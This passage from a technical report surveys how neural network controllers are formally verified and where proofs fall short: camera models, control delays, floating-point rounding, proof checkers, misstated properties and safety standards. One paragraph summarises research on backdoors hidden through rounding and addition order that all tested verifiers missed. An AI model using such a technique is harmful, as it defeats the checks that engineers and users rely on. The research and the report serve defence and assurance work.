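For a controller that works from camera images, even defining the sensor's error is hard. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures of 8 by 16 grey pixels. With 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10³⁰⁸ such pictures, and almost all of them are speckle that no camera would record. A proof covering all of them would probably fail, since some patterns of speckle would send the aircraft off the runway. The proof should instead cover a set that contains every picture the camera could take and few others, but nobody has a formula for which pictures of a runway are realistic.

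Verifiers of image networks usually let each pixel change by a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that this misses the structure of many real effects. A slight tilt of the camera can turn pixels along an edge from black to white, even though a single number describes the tilt. They model the uncertainty as geometric changes to the image and bound the images that each state can produce. Tools for ordinary control loops can then complete the verification.

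Another approach is to ignore the picture and bound the error in the perception network's estimate. The camera then becomes a sensor like the one above, with an error e. A bound that always holds is hard to find. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports average errors of 0.38 and 0.17 metres for two networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle, measured on pictures kept out of training. A proof needs the largest possible error, which an average over test pictures does not provide.

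Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a generative model, a network that generates the image for a given state. A verifier can then treat this network, the perception network, the controller and the plant as one loop. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which vary their images according to random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of those numbers does not correspond to any particular range of lighting or weather. Akinwande and colleagues instead trained a "world model" whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range.

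They applied the method to a car that has to brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The controller takes 32-by-32-pixel images as input and acts 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the car would stop in time from each one.

| Image model | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
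|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the 6,536 proofs came from working backwards from the unsafe states. Some of the failures may be unavoidable, because a car that starts too close and too fast cannot stop in time. In the colour version, nearly all of the undecided cells were ones the team had not yet analysed.

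Only the less realistic image model, the grey GAN, has a complete set of verdicts. Its pictures scored 0.45 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 for the colour world model. The originals came from a driving simulator, not a real camera. As Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, no formal guarantee connects the image model to the camera it replaces. Engineers can test a failure found in the image model on a real car, but such a test cannot confirm a proof of safety for every picture.

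To make verification easier, they also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network in the colour version with a convolutional one, an older and simpler design. In about ten GPU-hours, their method could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with the attention-based one. But the attention-based network was more than twice as accurate at judging distance.

An interface proof can avoid the image model if the safety filter reads a simpler sensor, such as the laser scanner on the rover described earlier. The proof then depends on the scanner's error and on whether it can detect every relevant obstacle.

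### Timing

In the 2026 competition for closed-loop tools, whether one controller passed depended on an assumption about timing. In the pendulum benchmark described earlier, the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets its target. But immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the controller then fails. In a simulation from one corner of the starting set, the pendulum does not reach the required range of angles in time.

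Both verdicts are correct because they concern different control loops. Reacting faster made this controller worse, so engineers cannot assume that a proof for a slow controller still holds when the controller runs on a faster computer.

Delay can do more damage. If each action in the running example arrives one step late, a state that starts at x = 1 grows uncorrected for the first step and can reach 1.3. The loop still settles eventually, but disturbances can then move the state anywhere within about ±0.59 instead of ±0.2. If the actions arrive two steps late, the state swings back and forth more and more widely, even without disturbances.

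Engineers account for a known delay by extending the state to include actions that have been sent but not yet applied, then proving the property for that larger system. They also have to measure the longest delay on the real hardware and decide what happens if an action takes longer than that. The Simplex design described earlier switches to the fallback controller whenever the network misses its deadline.

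### Rounding in the network

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

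Rounding can break properties that are easy to prove on paper. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in their neurons. Mathematically, it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

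Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a more cautious method would be immune to these errors. The method is a program that certifies that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture within a distance ε of a given one. Suppose the winning label leads by a margin m, and the margin can change by at most L for each unit of distance. The program approves the picture if m is greater than L·ε. L is usually an overestimate, which leaves some room for error. The program also has a formal proof of correctness and computes without rounding.

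Even so, Murray found pictures for which its approval was wrong, because the network itself still rounds. For ordinary networks, these failures occurred only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search of the test pictures found none at the standard test distances, which are between 0.14 and 0.3.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of the approved pictures, Murray found a nearby picture that the network labels differently. A similar change to a classifier of small colour photographs produced 370 wrong approvals.

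An attacker can also use rounding to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that some trigger switches on. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a network that is 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. The team ran ten verifier set-ups on networks of this kind, and all ten missed the backdoor. Another backdoor was active when a GPU processed pictures one at a time, but not ten at a time. The verifiers detected that one, but all missed a version that depends on rarer orders of addition. None of the team's own test environments triggered that version.

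Rounding is much less of a threat to an ordinary controller with a safety margin. If it changes the action in the running example by at most 0.000001, the disturbance limit rises from 0.1 to 0.100001, far below the 0.5 that the bounds can tolerate. A filter that lets the state reach the limit of 1 has no margin, so rounding could push the state past it. Its designers should enforce a slightly tighter limit than the one they need. When the network comes from an untrusted supplier, a margin chosen for ordinary rounding may not be enough.

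### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray adds a bound on the rounding error to the check, so that the margin m must exceed L·ε plus the most that rounding could change it. The new check rejected every approval that Murray had shown to be wrong. It takes a few milliseconds per picture on a laptop. AI systems wrote the formal proof under Murray's direction, and Murray audited its definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. In practice, the check runs in separate Python code that has no formal proof.

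Allowing for 32-bit rounding lowered the share of handwritten digits that the network provably labels correctly from 95.4% to 95.2%. For small colour photographs, the share fell from 36% to 17%, although measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised it to 28%. The method could not certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem for networks that use short number formats to save time and power.

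Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT is an exception among the competition's tools, since its developers state in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it remains sound under floating-point rounding.

The most direct approach is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 small C programs containing neural networks or parts of them. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, gave the wrong one on 3%, and left the rest unsolved. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Engineers therefore have to choose between these verifiers, which model rounding but rarely finish, and tools that handle larger networks but ignore rounding.

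### Checking the verifier's work

A bug in the verifier can cause it to wrongly report a property as verified. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

In the running example, suppose the claim is that the network's output never exceeds -0.7x by more than 0.1. The written proof could split [-1, 1] at zero and record which neuron is active in each half. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the interval and that the output equals -0.7x in both. It would not have to search for the split or choose a relaxation.

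Few verifiers can do this so far. Marabou can, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that its original checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Researchers have since built a checker and proved it correct in the same programming language. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first certified checker for neural network verification.

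Proofs can also become very large, because a hard problem may have to be split into many pieces that each need a separate argument. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove parts that a proof does not need. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the property for an abstract version of the network, then adds a second proof that the abstract version covers everything the original can do. Any verifier can search for a suitable abstract network, and the method produces a proof only after the search succeeds.

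A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still applies only to the network as the proof describes it. If that description uses exact arithmetic, the checker can also miss a backdoor that depends on rounding.

### Proving the wrong property

A proof can be correct and its model accurate even if the property proved is not the one people need. For example, an antibiotic controller that never gives any drug satisfies a rule against overdoses. A property can also be true only because no input meets its conditions. If someone mistypes the input range so that x must be both above 1 and below -1, a verifier can correctly report that every claim about those inputs holds.

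Mistakes are especially likely when one group of experts translates another's requirements. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) describes an example from a cooling tower. Engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range. Verifiers prove claims about all inputs, so the engineers had to submit the opposite claim, that the speed is never in that range. A verdict of "falsified" was then the good result, because it meant the network could choose such a speed, but someone who saw only the verdict could easily misread it.

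Even specialists' documents contain misleading descriptions. The 2026 competition report describes a collision avoidance advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and is probably a slip for feet per minute. If the description were programmed literally, the simulated pilot would never reach the advised rate and so would never stop accelerating. For another benchmark, the report requires a spacecraft-like body to avoid an unsafe set, then states that the aim is to show that this requirement does not hold. The benchmark is listed as verified for three tools, while immrax's result appears as "falsified" in a table and "verified" in the text.

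Engineers can catch many of these mistakes by testing the property before they try to prove it. They can check that some input satisfies the property's conditions, and that the property holds on recorded runs that experts consider good and fails on runs they consider bad. They can also give the verifier a claim they know is false and confirm that it finds a counterexample.

### What standards ask for

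IEC 61511 is the functional safety standard for process industries such as chemical manufacturing. According to Fink and colleagues, it does not address the use of neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. An operator could not justify using a network in that role by following the standard. A network can more easily take over ordinary control of the process while a conventional safety system protects the plant. An interface proof divides the work in the same way.

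Newer documents do address machine learning. Fink and colleagues name ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also divide the work of writing a specification among three kinds of expert:

1. A functional safety engineer analyses the risks and sets a general requirement, such as preventing the equipment from overheating.
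2. A control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a maximum temperature of 60°C.
3. A specialist in formal methods writes the limit as a formula that a verifier can read.

The group usually has to repeat these steps several times before the formula says what the safety engineer meant.

In guidance published in 2024, EASA, the European aviation regulator, asked developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that its training data represent those conditions. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A proof can support an application for approval only if the starting states, disturbances and sensor errors it assumes cover the conditions the developer has defined.

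### Questions to ask about a "verified" system

The questions that are easiest to answer come first, and a bad answer to one of them can make the rest unnecessary.

1. What exactly is the property? It may concern one pass through the network, a fixed number of steps or all future time. A halting claim should also state that the system stays stopped.
2. Could a useless or harmful system satisfy the same property?
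3. Which starting states does the proof cover, and can the machine start anywhere else?
4. Which version of the network does the proof cover, and has anyone retrained or compressed it since?
5. What plant model does the proof use, and how wrong can the model be before the claim fails?
6. How large an error in the sensor readings does the proof allow? If the system uses a camera, what represents the camera in the proof, and how did anyone compare it with the real one?
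7. How often does the controller act, how late can an action arrive, and does the proof cover the time between actions?
8. Does the proof allow for the rounding, number format and order of operations on the hardware that will run the network?
9. Is the verification method sound, and has an independent program checked the proof?
10. If safety depends on a filter or fallback controller, which sensors, actuators and power supplies have to keep working?
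11. What detects a broken assumption while the system is running, and can the system still reach a safe state by then?
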